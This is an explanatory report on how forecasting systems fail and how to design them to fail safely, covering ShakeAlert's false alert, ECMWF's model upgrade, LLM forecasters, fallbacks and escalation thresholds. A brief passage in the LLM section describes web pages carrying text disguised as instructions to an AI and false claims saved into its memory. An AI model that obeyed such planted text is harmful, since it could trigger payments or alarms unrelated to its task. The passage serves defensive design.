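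Requiring more stations would have stopped this alert, but it would also delay real ones. ShakeAlert issued its first message 16.3 seconds after a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake began east of Carson City in December 2024, and its last, using 31 stations, at 36.5 seconds (USGS, 2024). The first message gave Reno about six seconds' warning. If the system had waited another ten seconds for more stations, the strongest waves would have reached Reno before the alert.

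### How the false alert spread

ShakeAlert issued its first message about the false earthquake at 8:07 a.m. Pacific time, according to USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert Message Summary* (2025). The message predicted moderate shaking in Carson City and light shaking in Reno. Several channels passed it on, each with its own threshold. The government's Wireless Emergency Alerts go to places that can expect at least light shaking from an earthquake of magnitude 5.0 or more. MyShake, an app that Californians have downloaded four million times, sends alerts for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more and covers a larger area, including places where the shaking may only be weak. Its wider coverage is probably why phones sounded so far from Nevada.

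ShakeAlert has people on watch around the clock, but they checked the data only after the alert had gone out. They decided the alert was false, and within minutes USGS cancelled it and removed the earthquake from its website. ShakeAlert's automatic summary, generated five minutes after the first message, still described a magnitude 5.9 earthquake. At least one television station reported the earthquake as real, according to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*. One woman wrote that MyShake had woken her, but when she looked again the earthquake was no longer listed.

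The alert was the first ShakeAlert had sent the public for an earthquake that did not exist. The system had issued more than 170 alerts for real earthquakes since 2019, though some went to more people than they should have. Delivery had also failed before. In October 2023, MyShake sent a test alert at 3:19 a.m. instead of 10:19 a.m. because of what USGS called a time-zone mix-up. Better sensors or a better model would not have prevented that failure.

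### The official response

On 10 December, five Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to the director of USGS (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). They asked why several stations had reported shaking when there was none, and what safeguards check unusual readings before an alert goes out. They also asked how USGS was working with state and local officials to assess the effects, and what criteria determine when it alerts the public.

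California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said that the false alert put "a spotlight" on the Trump administration's cuts to federal agencies. The Interior Department, which oversees USGS, replied that the cause was "purely technical" and called it irresponsible to make the false alert a political issue. The published findings can't settle this argument because they describe technical faults but don't address whether more staff or money would have led someone to find them sooner.

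The January findings answered the lawmakers' first question and part of their second. USGS promised to change how the software recognises and processes false signals while keeping the speed that warnings need. It gave no date for the changes and does not appear to have announced since then that they are finished. The only fix on record from the first days was a temporary one, taking some Nevada stations offline from ShakeAlert during the investigation.

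Leaving those stations disconnected would also have had a drawback. On 13 April 2026, a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck near Silver Springs, Nevada, and a ShakeAlert notification reached Sacramento, according to CBS News' *5.7 magnitude earthquake in Nevada felt across Northern California*. The longer-term plan is to add stations. In September 2026, University of Nevada, Reno's *Earthquake early warning system coming to Nevada* described a proposal to extend ShakeAlert to all of Nevada. The proposal will go to Congress with a request for funds for the 2028 fiscal year.

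In March 2026, a USGS detection system reported several earthquakes of magnitude 3.2 to 3.8 that hadn't happened, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). No phone alarms sounded, which is consistent with MyShake's minimum magnitude of 4.5. In June, ShakeAlert initially overestimated a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in northern California, so the warning reached Reno, more than 180 miles away. In *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (Palma, 2026), Rowe said she would rather get an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered.

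### The warnings that came too late

An earlier failure makes Rowe's preference easier to understand. In July 2019, earthquakes of magnitude 6.4 and 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest in southern California. McGuire and colleagues report that ShakeAlert could not have given significant warning of strong shaking in the first earthquake. In the second, only about 25–30% of the places with strong shaking could have received a usable warning, and none of the recorded sites with very strong shaking could have, even if delivery had been instant.

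Data transmission problems contributed to the underestimate, but the model also had a flaw. EPIC estimates magnitude from only the first four or five seconds of P-waves at each station, while a large earthquake can keep growing for much longer. The version of the system then in use gave EPIC's estimate far more weight than the one from FinDer, a program that tracks a growing rupture. The combined estimate could not have reached 7.1 even if every sensor and data link had worked.

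The developers missed this flaw because they had tested the software mainly on small and moderate earthquakes and scored it on how accurately it estimated magnitude and how few false alerts it sent. ShakeAlert did very well on those tests. After Ridgecrest, the team added many more cases and a new measure that gives higher scores for longer warning times where shaking is strong. It also overhauled the model, and the new version went live in March 2024.

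Early estimates of a large earthquake's magnitude can be far too low. When a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino in December 2024, EPIC's first estimate was 5.6, according to *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*. The earthquake was offshore, with few stations nearby. The system can revise its estimate as more data arrive, but a threshold set just above 5.6 would have held back the first alert.

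ShakeAlert's false alert in 2025 drew far more attention than a weakness in how it handles large earthquakes would have drawn before one struck. Both problems need fixing, but the fixes can conflict, since stricter data checks may prevent false alarms while delaying real warnings.

### When upstream software changes

At ShakeAlert, bad data produced a bad forecast. A forecast can also get worse when its input data improve, as ECMWF found in 2026 when it prepared to upgrade its physics-based model to Cycle 50r1.

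ECMWF had been running four outside AI models as an experiment: Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and Nvidia's FourCastNet. Each started from ECMWF's estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, called the analysis. The upgrade would change that analysis, but the models would still receive a complete set of temperatures, winds and pressures in the usual format, so no software check would flag an error.

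*Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) describes how ECMWF tested the effect in advance. For 21 January to 20 March 2026, ECMWF ran the AI models from the new analysis and compared their errors with those of the same models started from the old analysis. It also tested version 1.1 of its own AIFS.

The physics-based model became more accurate with the upgrade, but none of the AI models did. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet performed about as well as before, while GraphCast, Aurora and the AIFS got worse.

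The difference came from how developers had trained the models. AI models mostly train on reconstructed weather from a 2016 version of ECMWF's physics-based model. Some developers then train them further, or fine-tune them, on more recent data from ECMWF's live forecasts. This makes the models more accurate by adapting them to the data they will receive in daily use, but it also makes them more dependent on the details of those data. All three models that got worse had been fine-tuned, and the two that held steady had not.

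Averaging over the northern hemisphere could have hidden some of the loss of accuracy. The models' average bias there hardly changed, but GraphCast's forecasts became colder over north-eastern Europe and Russia, possibly because the upgrade changed how ECMWF represents sea ice. This cooling increased GraphCast's errors in that region.

ECMWF solved the problem for its own model, AIFS, by fine-tuning version 2 partly on data from a prototype of the upgrade. It stopped running the four outside models when the upgrade took effect in May. The loss of accuracy prompted that decision, but Ben Bouallègue and colleagues also give other reasons. Aurora and Pangu-Weather don't forecast rain and snow, the developers of GraphCast and FourCastNet have since released newer models, and the German, Canadian and American weather services now publish their own AI forecasts.

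The test covered only two months, so it can't show how the models would have done in summer. ECMWF was well placed to run it because it knew the upgrade was coming and had the new data before anyone else. It warned other organisations to expect similar effects if they fine-tune models on its analysis. An institution that buys forecasts from one of those organisations may not know that the system uses ECMWF's data.

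### When the world changes

ECMWF's upgrade is an example of distribution shift, a change in the world or the data that makes new cases differ from those developers used to build a model. Unlike most changes in human behaviour, the upgrade had a date and a version number.

Google Flu Trends, a well-known forecasting failure, estimated current flu activity from what people searched for on Google. Its estimates, published from 2008 to 2015, were available sooner than official figures from doctors. But people also search for flu when it is in the news, and Google kept changing how its search engine suggested terms. *The Parable of Google Flu*, a 2014 article in *Science* by Lazer and colleagues, showed that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. A simple projection from the official figures, which arrived about two weeks late, was more accurate.

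Flu forecasting in the United States now depends much less on any one model or data source. Through its FluSight programme, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collects weekly probability forecasts of hospital admissions from many research teams and combines them. It can then compare each team's forecasts with the admissions hospitals report.

### Pressure to change a forecast

People can also cause a failure by changing a forecast after the system produces it. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues list adjusting undesirable forecasts as a cause of failure, and note that the people who do it often mean well. A sales director may raise a weak forecast to keep up morale, or an official may lower a flood probability to avoid alarming people. After such a change, the published forecast is no longer well calibrated, even if the original was.

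These changes are hard to study because forecasting mostly happens inside organisations. According to Rostami-Tabar and colleagues, many organisations have little incentive to report failures, and some may hide them to protect their reputation. Responsibility is also hard to trace when several departments have worked on the same forecast. If the organisation saves only the final version, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or someone changed a good forecast.

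Adjusting a model's forecast can be justified, because a person may have information that the model lacks. Institutions can check by recording both the original and adjusted forecasts and comparing them with the outcomes. If managers' adjustments nearly always move the forecast in the direction they prefer and make it less accurate, pressure is a more likely explanation than inside knowledge.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

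A forecast about people can change what they do, whereas a flood warning doesn't affect how much rain falls. A warning that a bank may fail can lead customers to withdraw their money and so cause the failure. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If a hospital treats patients because a model rates them as high-risk, fewer of them will become seriously ill, and the model's risk estimates will seem to have been too high.

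This can mislead anyone who tries to correct the model from its record. Suppose it gives 1,000 patients a 40% risk of becoming seriously ill, which is correct if they receive no extra treatment. The hospital gives extra treatment to everyone with a risk above 30%, and this halves the risk, so only 200 of them become seriously ill instead of 400. In the record, the predicted risk is 40% and the observed rate is 20%. If developers retrain the model on these results, similar patients will get a score of 20% the following year. That is below the hospital's threshold, so they will receive no extra treatment, and 400 of every 1,000 will become seriously ill.

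The hospital decided whom to treat using the new model, which is right about treated patients, instead of the original, which was right about untreated ones. To avoid this, developers need to record who received treatment and estimate what would have happened to them without it, which is much harder than comparing forecasts with outcomes. Xu and colleagues list this kind of feedback among the problems researchers still need to solve for LLM forecasters.

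### Failures particular to LLM forecasters

LLM forecasters can fail in all the ways described so far, and in some new ways because of their design. The first is that answers can leak into the system's tests before anyone uses it.

Suppose a developer tests in October how well a system would have predicted a central bank's June decision. The decision may have been in the language model's training data, or the system's search tool may find an article written after the meeting. Xu and colleagues call the first problem parametric leakage and the second feature leakage. Either can make a system appear to forecast very well when it has only recalled or looked up the result. A date filter on the search tool reduces feature leakage but does not affect parametric leakage.

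The surest remedy is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, as ForecastBench does, but then developers have to wait for results. Many don't test very systematically in the meantime. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 people who had built prize-winning forecasting bots for recent tournaments. These builders often tested only as opportunities came up, and they frequently added complexity that did not help. Less successful builders may well have had more trouble.

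The language model in a forecasting system may not improve its forecasts. Xu and colleagues cite a study that removed the language model from several systems for forecasting series of numbers and found that accuracy stayed the same or improved. A buyer should therefore ask for a comparison with a simpler method on the same data. Language models may still be useful for questions that depend on news or policy.

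#### Unreliable evidence

Most LLM forecasters search for information before they answer, and their forecasts depend heavily on the quality of what they find. One of the most successful bot builders whom Dhawka and colleagues interviewed described a question whose answer depended on a count of cities. His bot opened the relevant website, requested an image of the page, counted 29 dots on it, and assigned a 90% probability to 29 cities.

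That is impressive research, but it shows how much a forecast can depend on one page. If the page had been out of date, or the bot had missed a dot, the same steps would have produced a confident wrong answer. Xu and colleagues caution that forecasts based on news, company filings or health reports may be no more accurate or better calibrated than those of specialised models, while needing far more computing power.

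Combining several forecasts doesn't necessarily solve this. The standard template for the tournament bots takes the mean or median of forecasts from several AI models, which helps when the models make different mistakes. But if they all read the same false article, they may make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation. ShakeAlert's three stations agreed for much the same reason.

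#### Overconfidence

Xu and colleagues report that LLM forecasters are often poorly calibrated. Overconfidence, in which probabilities are too close to 0% or 100%, is especially harmful for decisions that need high certainty.

If a city can spend 8 million on an evacuation to prevent a loss of 10 million, its action threshold is an 80% chance of disaster. If a system forecasts a 95% chance when the true chance is 70%, evacuating appears to save 1.5 million on average (95% of 10 million, minus 8 million) but actually loses an average of 1 million. A forecast of 75% would also be too high, but the city would have correctly chosen not to evacuate.

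Xu and colleagues also review evidence that small changes to the input can affect the forecasts. This sensitivity is harder to correct than a steady bias. An institution can test for it before any outcome is known by asking the same question in several wordings. If the answers range from 40% to 80%, a single answer of 60% deserves little confidence, however good its explanation.

#### Permission to act

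A wrong forecast does harm only when someone or something acts on it. Many LLM forecasters can use tools, and the risk depends on which ones. Xu and colleagues describe a general design in which a system can search, call other programs, save information to a memory and delegate work, choosing each step based on the results so far. An error in a system that can only read and calculate produces a bad number, but if the system can also send money or issue alerts, the same error can trigger a payment or a false alarm before anyone has seen the forecast.

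If a forecasting system saves a false claim from an unreliable website in its memory, it may use that claim again weeks later, when nobody remembers where it came from. Web pages can also contain text written to look like instructions to an AI system. A forecaster that follows those instructions may do something unrelated to its question.

ShakeAlert also acts without a person's approval, but its designers decided in advance which messages it could send and at what magnitude and level of shaking. Even its false alert was a type of message they had planned for. An LLM forecaster with broad permissions chooses its own next step, so misreading one web page could lead to an action that nobody had thought to test.

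## How can a forecasting system be built to fail safely?

Engineers who run telephone networks, power grids and large websites expect parts of them to break, and design the rest so that somebody notices quickly and the service continues in some form. Most of their methods also work for forecasting, but these methods handle missing forecasts much better than wrong ones, because a wrong forecast can be hard to notice. A 10% flood forecast looks the same whether the gauge behind it is working or jammed.

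### How much failure to allow

A service target is a promise about performance that anyone can check. A flood service might promise that 99% of its forecasts will reach the city by a scheduled time. If it issues four a day, or 1,460 a year, about 15 can be late or missing. Engineers call this allowance an error budget. While some of it remains, the team can install upgrades and accept a little risk. Once it runs out, the team stops making changes and works on reliability. A 99.9% target would allow only one or two failures a year and cost far more to meet.

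ECMWF offers some paying customers their data as soon as it is ready, which saves about 15 to 45 minutes on average, but it counts a delivery as late only after the scheduled time. A customer that relies on the early delivery could therefore miss its own deadline on a day when ECMWF met its target.

An error budget will show that a service is slowly becoming less reliable, but it won't catch wrong forecasts that arrive on time. False alarms shouldn't count against the budget, because a council that grits its roads at a 12.5% chance of ice should expect many false alarms. The service needs a separate target for calibration, which it can judge only over many events. A simple budget also counts all missing forecasts equally, although one missing forecast during a monsoon flood may matter more than ten in the dry season. The service could set a smaller budget for the monsoon months.

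### Bad inputs and old forecasts

Input checks test each reading before the model uses it. They can reject a river level that is physically impossible, or one that has risen faster than the river can. They can also detect a jammed gauge by looking for readings that never change. Readings from a working gauge may also hardly change in the dry season, so comparing them with readings from the next gauge upstream is a useful second test.

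ECMWF routinely does much of this work. Its log of observation problems for January 2025 includes missing station reports and balloon soundings after a cybersecurity incident at a South African data hub, which lasted nearly three weeks. One satellite instrument delivered less data because of a calibration problem, and ECMWF blocked another of that instrument's channels over land. It also began receiving reports from new weather stations in Tajikistan, but at first only monitored their quality.

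Such checks work well for values that are impossible or out of line with their neighbours. They can miss errors that are plausible or that several neighbours share, as happened with ShakeAlert's false earthquake. Stricter checks also reject more of the genuine extremes that a warning service most needs.

Another simple protection is for the software to stamp each forecast with the age of its oldest essential input, as well as the time of issue. Suppose the weather forecast fails to arrive and the river model runs anyway, using yesterday's rainfall file. The flood forecast will still carry today's date, but the city's computer can use the age of the input to reject any forecast that depends on data more than, say, 12 hours old. This check won't catch a jammed gauge that keeps sending the same old reading with the current time.

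Customers can set up an alarm that goes off when a forecast is late. On 14 March 2026, an automatic monitor at the energy forecaster Rebase Energy reported a delayed ECMWF forecast, according to a status notice copied by IsDown (2026). The company worked on its downloads and was receiving forecasts again two days later.

WindBorne Systems, whose AI weather ensemble starts from ECMWF's data, had a similar problem on 10 September 2025. Its *Previous incidents* (2025) records that the data did not arrive, which delayed the ensemble but not the company's single forecasts. After another delay that week, WindBorne began adding other ways to receive the data. On 1 October, however, the ensemble was late at ECMWF itself, so an extra delivery route could not have helped.

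### Why alarms can take years

A drift alarm on the inputs compares recent data with the model's training data. It might track each input's average, spread and share of missing values. Because it doesn't need outcomes, it can detect a change within days. If a hospital began admitting much older patients, for example, the alarm could go off in the first week.

An alarm on the inputs would miss a change in what the inputs mean. Google searches for flu symptoms look the same whether people are ill or have just watched a news report about flu. Input alarms also produce many false alarms. If a system monitors 200 inputs and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, staff will get about two false alarms a day and may soon stop reading the alerts.

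An alarm based on forecast scores can detect a loss of accuracy even when nobody anticipated the cause, because the scores compare forecasts with outcomes. But it needs enough outcomes to do this.

Suppose a system's "20%" forecasts used to be right, but the events now happen 30% of the time. To find how many resolved forecasts a monitor needs, let p be the stated probability and r the rate at which the events now happen. The number is roughly

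n ≈ [(1.96√(p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(r(1 − r))) / (r − p)]²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Here the numerator is 1.96 × 0.4 + 0.84 × 0.458, or about 1.17. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 137 forecasts.

| Stated probability | Actual rate after the change | Resolved forecasts needed | Time needed at one a week |
|---|---|---|---|
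| 20% | 40% | 36 | 8 months |
| 20% | 30% | 137 | Over 2½ years |
| 20% | 25% | About 530 | 10 years |
| 1% | 2% | About 980 | 19 years |

The formula is approximate, especially in the last row, but that row describes the most worrying case. A system could underestimate the chance of a rare disaster by half for almost two decades before its record reliably showed the error.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that outcomes are independent and that the test is run only once, at the end. Forty successive forecasts of the same flood will all be right or wrong together, so they count for little more than one. A monitor that tests every week at the 5% level will raise far more false alarms than a single test would, so it needs a stricter threshold and therefore more data.

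Late outcomes cause a different delay. A bank that makes 1,000 loans a month has plenty of cases, but if it needs a year to learn whether a borrower has defaulted, it will make 12,000 loans before it has the first month's results.

ECMWF has far more chances to check its forecasts than a fund that pays out for a one-in-five-year flood on a single river, because it can compare them with the weather at thousands of places every day. It monitors their accuracy continually and publishes the statistics, as ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes.

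A flood service can evaluate its forecasts sooner by combining the records of many rivers, though the average may then hide a fault on one river. It can also score forecasts of daily water levels instead of floods, but a model may predict ordinary levels well and extremes poorly.

The service can also test the system without waiting for new outcomes, by running the same set of old cases through it every day and comparing the results with those it saved earlier. An unexpected difference means the software or its settings have changed. LLM forecasters may give slightly different answers each time, so for them the service has to compare averages over several runs. This test could reveal within a day that a supplier had replaced the language model, but it can't detect a change in the world.

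### Testing an upgrade before relying on it

Upgrades introduce many faults, but the team knows when an upgrade is coming and can prepare for it. In shadow running, the team runs the new system alongside the old one without acting on the new system's output. In a staged release, the team provides the new forecasts first to a few users or for a low-risk decision. In a rollback, the team returns to the old version if the new one causes trouble.

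ECMWF's upgrade of May 2026 shows how much work this can involve. ECMWF planned an alpha phase for scientific and technical tests, a beta phase that included running the new cycle in real time, and a final phase in which users received test data. The final phase began on 19 February, with the new physics-based model running in parallel with the one in use, according to ECMWF's *IFS Cycle 50r1 enters the Release Candidate Phase* (2026). ECMWF told all users they had to test the data, because file names and settings would change as well as the forecasts. The new AIFS had a shorter test, planned to last about one working month from late March.

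ECMWF's *Data Support News* (2025) announced in December that user testing would start in late January, and the launch was due in April, but both dates slipped. ECMWF could have kept to April by cutting the tests short, but it let them run for nearly twelve weeks, longer than the planned two months or so. From 30 April until the day after the launch on 12 May, it also froze the tool that users choose their forecast products with, according to ECMWF's *Confirmation* (2026).

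The test data had at least one error. On ECMWF's forum, Rabi asked in *TC trajectory data for 50r1* why the tropical cyclone files didn't match the description of the new system. ECMWF replied that some of the archived test tracks were wrong, and that it had stopped archiving them a few days earlier and had now fixed the problem. Nobody had to rely on those tracks in a real storm, because the old system was still producing the official forecasts.

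Shadow running is good at exposing crashes, format changes and differences from the old forecasts. It may not show how the system performs when every user switches to it, because a sudden change in demand is hard to reproduce in a test. By 20 May, a user had reported on ECMWF's forum that the open data store had been slow since the upgrade, though the upgrade may not have been the cause.

A bigger gap is that a trial may not include any rare events. A flood service on the Jamuna that tested a new model from February to May would see no monsoon floods. The service could also test the model on past floods, provided the developers hadn't trained it on them.

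ECMWF had a milder version of this problem when it retrained the AIFS to work with the new analysis. According to ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026), the experimental data from the upgraded system covered only mid-May to September 2024 and December 2024. Retraining removed nearly all of the loss of accuracy, which had reached 20% for near-surface temperature, but forecasts of Arctic temperatures remained slightly worse. ECMWF thinks this is probably because the data included too little winter sea ice.

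Because of this dependence, ECMWF launched both models together. It switched all users over at the same time, so it could stage the change only during testing. A flood service could instead begin with one river, or use the new forecasts to start preparations but not to release cash. This limits the harm from faults that appear early, though the first river may not have the conditions that cause problems on other rivers.

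#### Going back to the old version

Rollback only helps with faults that came with the upgrade. It won't repair a broken gauge or a model that no longer fits the world, and it can't recall a payment. It also requires the inputs that the old version expects. Going back to version 1 of the AIFS while keeping the new analysis would have brought back the larger temperature errors. To get the old performance, ECMWF would have had to restore the previous physics-based cycle too.

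Sleigh (2026), in *ECMWF Updates*, says that future upgrades to the physics-based system will very probably require a new AIFS as well. *Blog from May, 2026* (2026) explains that ECMWF also recalibrates its rainfall post-processing with every new cycle, which was particularly important this time because the upgrade changed how the model simulates convection.

ECMWF's next upgrade, Cycle 50r2, should leave its weather forecasts essentially unchanged, but it will move all data to a newer file format. Users can't opt out, according to ECMWF's *Upcoming IFS and AIFS changes with user impacts*. Sleigh describes a six-month test phase, expected to start in late 2026, with the launch planned for the second quarter of 2027. The test is twice as long as the one for Cycle 50r1 because users' own software is the part most likely to break.

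### What a second system adds

If one forecasting system might fail, the obvious protection is to run two. How much this helps depends on what they share.

Suppose each of two systems produces four forecasts a day and fails 1% of the time, or about 15 times a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same run is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. With 1,460 runs a year, they would both fail on the same run about once in seven years.

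Now suppose half of each system's failures come from an input that both use. Both fail whenever that input does, which happens on 0.5% of runs, or 7.3 times a year. Separate failures that happen to coincide add only 0.04 a year. They therefore fail together about seven times a year, fifty times as often as the independent pair.

If each of two systems fails with probability f and a share s of its failures comes from a common cause, the chance that both fail together is about sf + ((1 − s)f)². With f at 1%, even a share of 1% roughly doubles the rate of joint failures, to one every three and a half years at four runs a day. This calculation treats runs as independent, but outages often last longer than one run. A single outage of less than two days could cause seven joint failures.

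A third system that uses the same input would hardly help, because it would fail along with the others. A crude system with its own inputs could help much more. Even if it failed 5% of the time, all three would fail together only about once every two years and nine months. An institution choosing a backup should therefore be willing to give up some accuracy for independence.

ECMWF's two models are partly independent. They calculate the next ten days in different ways, so a mistake in how the physics-based model treats storms may not appear in the AIFS. If the models disagree, a forecaster has good reason to look more closely. Agreement is weaker evidence because both models start from the same analysis, or estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and an error in it can affect both forecasts.

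ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows that the AIFS receives each day's observations only through that analysis. Eulalie Boucher, who works on machine learning at the centre, calls this a "hard dependency" in *ECMWF Updates*. A late analysis delays both forecasts, and any error in it affects the starting point of both.

ECMWF is trying to remove the link, partly for resilience, by using AI systems that learn to forecast directly from observations, without an analysis. It has run a prototype in real time. Tony McNally, who leads ECMWF's work on turning observations into the analysis, cautions in *ECMWF Updates* that standalone machine-learned systems are "not yet operationally proven". They would also still rely on many of the same satellites and stations as the physics-based system.

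### When ECMWF went offline

ECMWF's website and data stores went offline at about 13:00 UTC on 12 February 2025, less than two weeks before the AIFS became operational. Users did not know why at first. On a mailing list for people who exchange weather data, Sebenste (2025), in *Massive ECMWF outage*, asked whether it was planned maintenance. Others wondered whether a cable had broken, perhaps under the Atlantic, though one pointed out that he could still reach other European sites.

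Commodity Weather Group's *ECMWF 12z Delays* (2025) shows the effect on a customer. At 17:27 UTC, the company reported that it could not get any files and that ECMWF's status page was also down. The services came back at about 19:00, according to Sebenste, but the forecast based on noon conditions was still missing. At 21:25, ECMWF told Commodity Weather Group that this forecast had started running. Delivery began about half an hour later and was essentially complete by 23:35.

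ECMWF apologised on X during the outage and told the company that it had connectivity problems. It does not appear to have published a fuller account of the cause, and its 2025 annual report doesn't mention the outage. Customers therefore can't tell whether ECMWF has fixed the cause or whether the same problem could disable both of today's models.

The outage was minor relative to an error budget of 15 late forecasts a year, but it affected every product and customer at once and also disabled the status page. A status page is most useful when it runs on separate computers with a separate network connection.

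ECMWF's data centre in Bologna has two connections to the electricity supply, two network routes, two computer halls, and enough diesel to run for 72 hours (Treiber, 2024). *Past, present, and future of HPC at ECMWF* (Hawkins, 2025) also lists four computing clusters and duplicate storage for urgent work. These backups protect against the loss of one cable or cluster, but they are all in Bologna, where a power outage on 28 June 2026 disrupted forecast delivery, the archive and the data stores (ECMWF, 2026). Most services had resumed by the next day.

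Copies of forecast data stored elsewhere can help with some outages. In *Webinar 2*, Plumridge and Haiden (2025) advise users to download open forecasts from other cloud providers when ECMWF's own server is busy. Those copies may still be available if ECMWF's website goes down, but they can't include a forecast that ECMWF hasn't yet produced.

The US National Weather Service spreads its backups more widely. It has twin supercomputers in Manassas, Virginia, and Phoenix, Arizona, so that one can take over if the other fails. Each local forecast office also has backup offices that can issue its forecasts and warnings if its staff have to evacuate or lose their connection. These backups work well against a local disaster, but they have limits. The twin computers run the same models, so a software error could affect both, and a large storm may keep the backup office busy with its own warnings.

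### A list of fallbacks

A service should decide in advance what it will use when the main forecast is missing. For a flood service on the Jamuna, the list might look like this:

1. The river forecast based on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.
2. A river forecast based on the AIFS.
3. The previous forecast, if it is less than a day old.
4. A river forecast based on another weather centre's data.
5. An estimate from gauges upstream, which gives less warning.
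6. The long-run frequency of floods at that time of year.

The first two items already exist side by side. GloFAS, which the Bangladesh scheme uses, now includes a forecast based on the AIFS, according to Matthieu Chevallier, ECMWF's head of evaluation, in *ECMWF Updates*. But both depend on the analysis, so if it is missing, the service will have to go straight to the third item. The fifth is much cruder but needs no weather forecast.

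The rule for moving down the list should be simple enough for software to apply, such as "use the next source if this one is more than 12 hours old". Every forecast should also show which source it came from, because a user who normally gets ten days' warning needs to know when the forecast covers only two days.

Services also have to test their fallbacks. Passwords expire and file formats change while a backup sits unused, so a service that never tests its backup may discover during a flood that it stopped working months earlier. European Weather Cloud's *Status Dashboard* lists a failover test, a deliberate switch to backup equipment, for part of ECMWF's cloud on 12 October 2026.

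The last item on the list, the long-run frequency or base rate, is always available but may never lead to action. The Jamuna reaches the flood level set in the 2020 scheme about one year in five. If those floods were spread evenly over a four-month monsoon, the chance of one in any ten-day period would be a little under 2%. The scheme required a chance above 50% to pay, so it would never pay if it relied on the base rate. The fund should decide beforehand whether that is acceptable.

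A fallback doesn't help with a silent failure, because the software gets no signal to switch to it. Comparing the sources while all of them are running can help reveal such a failure. If the main forecast predicts that the river will stay low while the gauges upstream are rising fast, somebody should find out why.

### What to do when there is no forecast

When even the fallbacks fail, the system can issue nothing, repeat the last forecast, or raise a precautionary alarm, but none of these is always safe.

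When a forecast is missing, the base rate can replace it, and the right default depends on whether that rate is above or below the action threshold. For the city whose flood barriers cost 3 million to put up and prevent 10 million of damage, if the base rate of flooding is 2%, doing nothing costs an average of 0.2 million and is therefore cheaper than putting up the barriers. A council deciding whether to grit its roads may need the opposite default. If ice forms on 40% of January nights and the council's action threshold is 12.5%, it should grit whenever the forecast is missing.

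When a new forecast fails to arrive, the last one is often a better fallback than the base rate if the thing being forecast changes slowly. If yesterday's forecast gave a 60% chance of a flood next week, the city should still take it into account when today's is missing. For an earthquake alert, a forecast even a minute old is useless. Sounding an alarm whenever the sensors lost contact would make people take cover for no reason, so silence is the better default for earthquake alerts, even though it will sometimes be fatal.

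A missing warning can also mislead staff. If a hospital's sepsis software stops working, a nurse may see no warning on the screen and assume that the patient is at low risk. The screen should state that no score is available, so that staff go back to their usual checks. Where there is time, the system can pass the decision to a person.

A missing forecast may be a sign of danger, because storms cut power lines and floods wash away gauges. Suppose a gauge fails on 1% of ordinary days but on 25% of flood days, and floods occur on 2% of days. In 10,000 days, the gauge will fail on 50 of the 200 flood days and 98 of the 9,800 ordinary days. When the gauge fails, the chance of a flood is therefore 50 in 148, or about 34%. That is above the city's 30% threshold, so the city should put up its barriers when the gauge fails.

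## When should the system hand a decision to a person?

Escalation means passing a decision from the system to a person instead of acting on the system's output. Without escalation, the system acts on all of its mistakes. But escalation takes up the person's time and can delay a warning, and the person may also be wrong. Escalating every case would save no work, so an institution needs a rule for which cases to escalate and enough people to handle them.

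### The escalation threshold

Suppose a bank uses a system to decide loan applications. A wrong decision costs the bank $200 on average, and a review by an employee costs $50. If the system's decision has probability p of being right, acting on it costs an average of (1 − p) × $200. Assume for now that the employee is always right, so escalating the decision to them costs only the $50 for the review. The system should then go ahead when p is 90%, because acting costs $20 on average, but escalate when p is 70%, because acting costs $60.

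The two costs are equal when p is 75%. In general, the system should escalate when

p < 1 − (cost of the person's time ÷ cost of an error)

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. In this example, an error costs four times as much as a review. If it cost 20 times as much, the threshold would be 95%. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out the best rule for rejecting uncertain cases.

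The rule needs an accurate p, because any steady bias in the system's estimate raises the average cost, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?*. If the bank's system is overconfident by 10 percentage points, it will act on applications where its real chance of being right is between 65% and 75%. At 65%, acting costs $70 on average, compared with $50 for a review.

The escalation threshold, which determines when the system should call an expert, is different from the action threshold, the chance of a flood at which protection is worth its cost. In the city whose barriers cost 3 million and prevent 10 million of damage, putting them up needlessly wastes 3 million. Leaving them down when a flood comes costs the city 7 million more than putting them up would have. Suppose that calling an expert costs 350,000, mostly through delay, and that the expert always knows whether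 a flood is coming. The system should then leave the barriers down by itself only if the forecast chance of a flood is at most 5%, and put them up by itself only if that chance is at least 88%. Between those limits, it should call the expert. Real experts make mistakes, and allowing for those mistakes makes this range narrower.

### When the person can be wrong too

Suppose the bank's employee is right 85% of the time. Escalating now costs $50 for the review plus an average of $30 for the employee's mistakes (15% of $200), or $80 in total. Acting is cheaper than that whenever p is above 60%. If the person is right with probability q, the system should escalate when

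p < q − (cost of the person's time ÷ cost of an error)

which here is 85% − 25% = 60%. An application at 70% should go to a perfect reviewer but not to this one. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the same formula for a small language model that can hand its work to a stronger model.

Under the formula, better reviewers should get more cases. If training raises q from 85% to 95%, the threshold rises from 60% to 70%, so a bank that trains its reviewers may need more of them.

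If reviewers aren't accurate enough, the system shouldn't escalate at all. On a yes/no decision where both kinds of error cost the same, a calibrated system is right at least half the time, because otherwise it could do better by giving the opposite answer. Its confidence never falls below 50%, so a threshold lower than that would never lead to escalation. If an error costs four times as much as a review, a reviewer has to be right more than 75% of the time to be worth calling.

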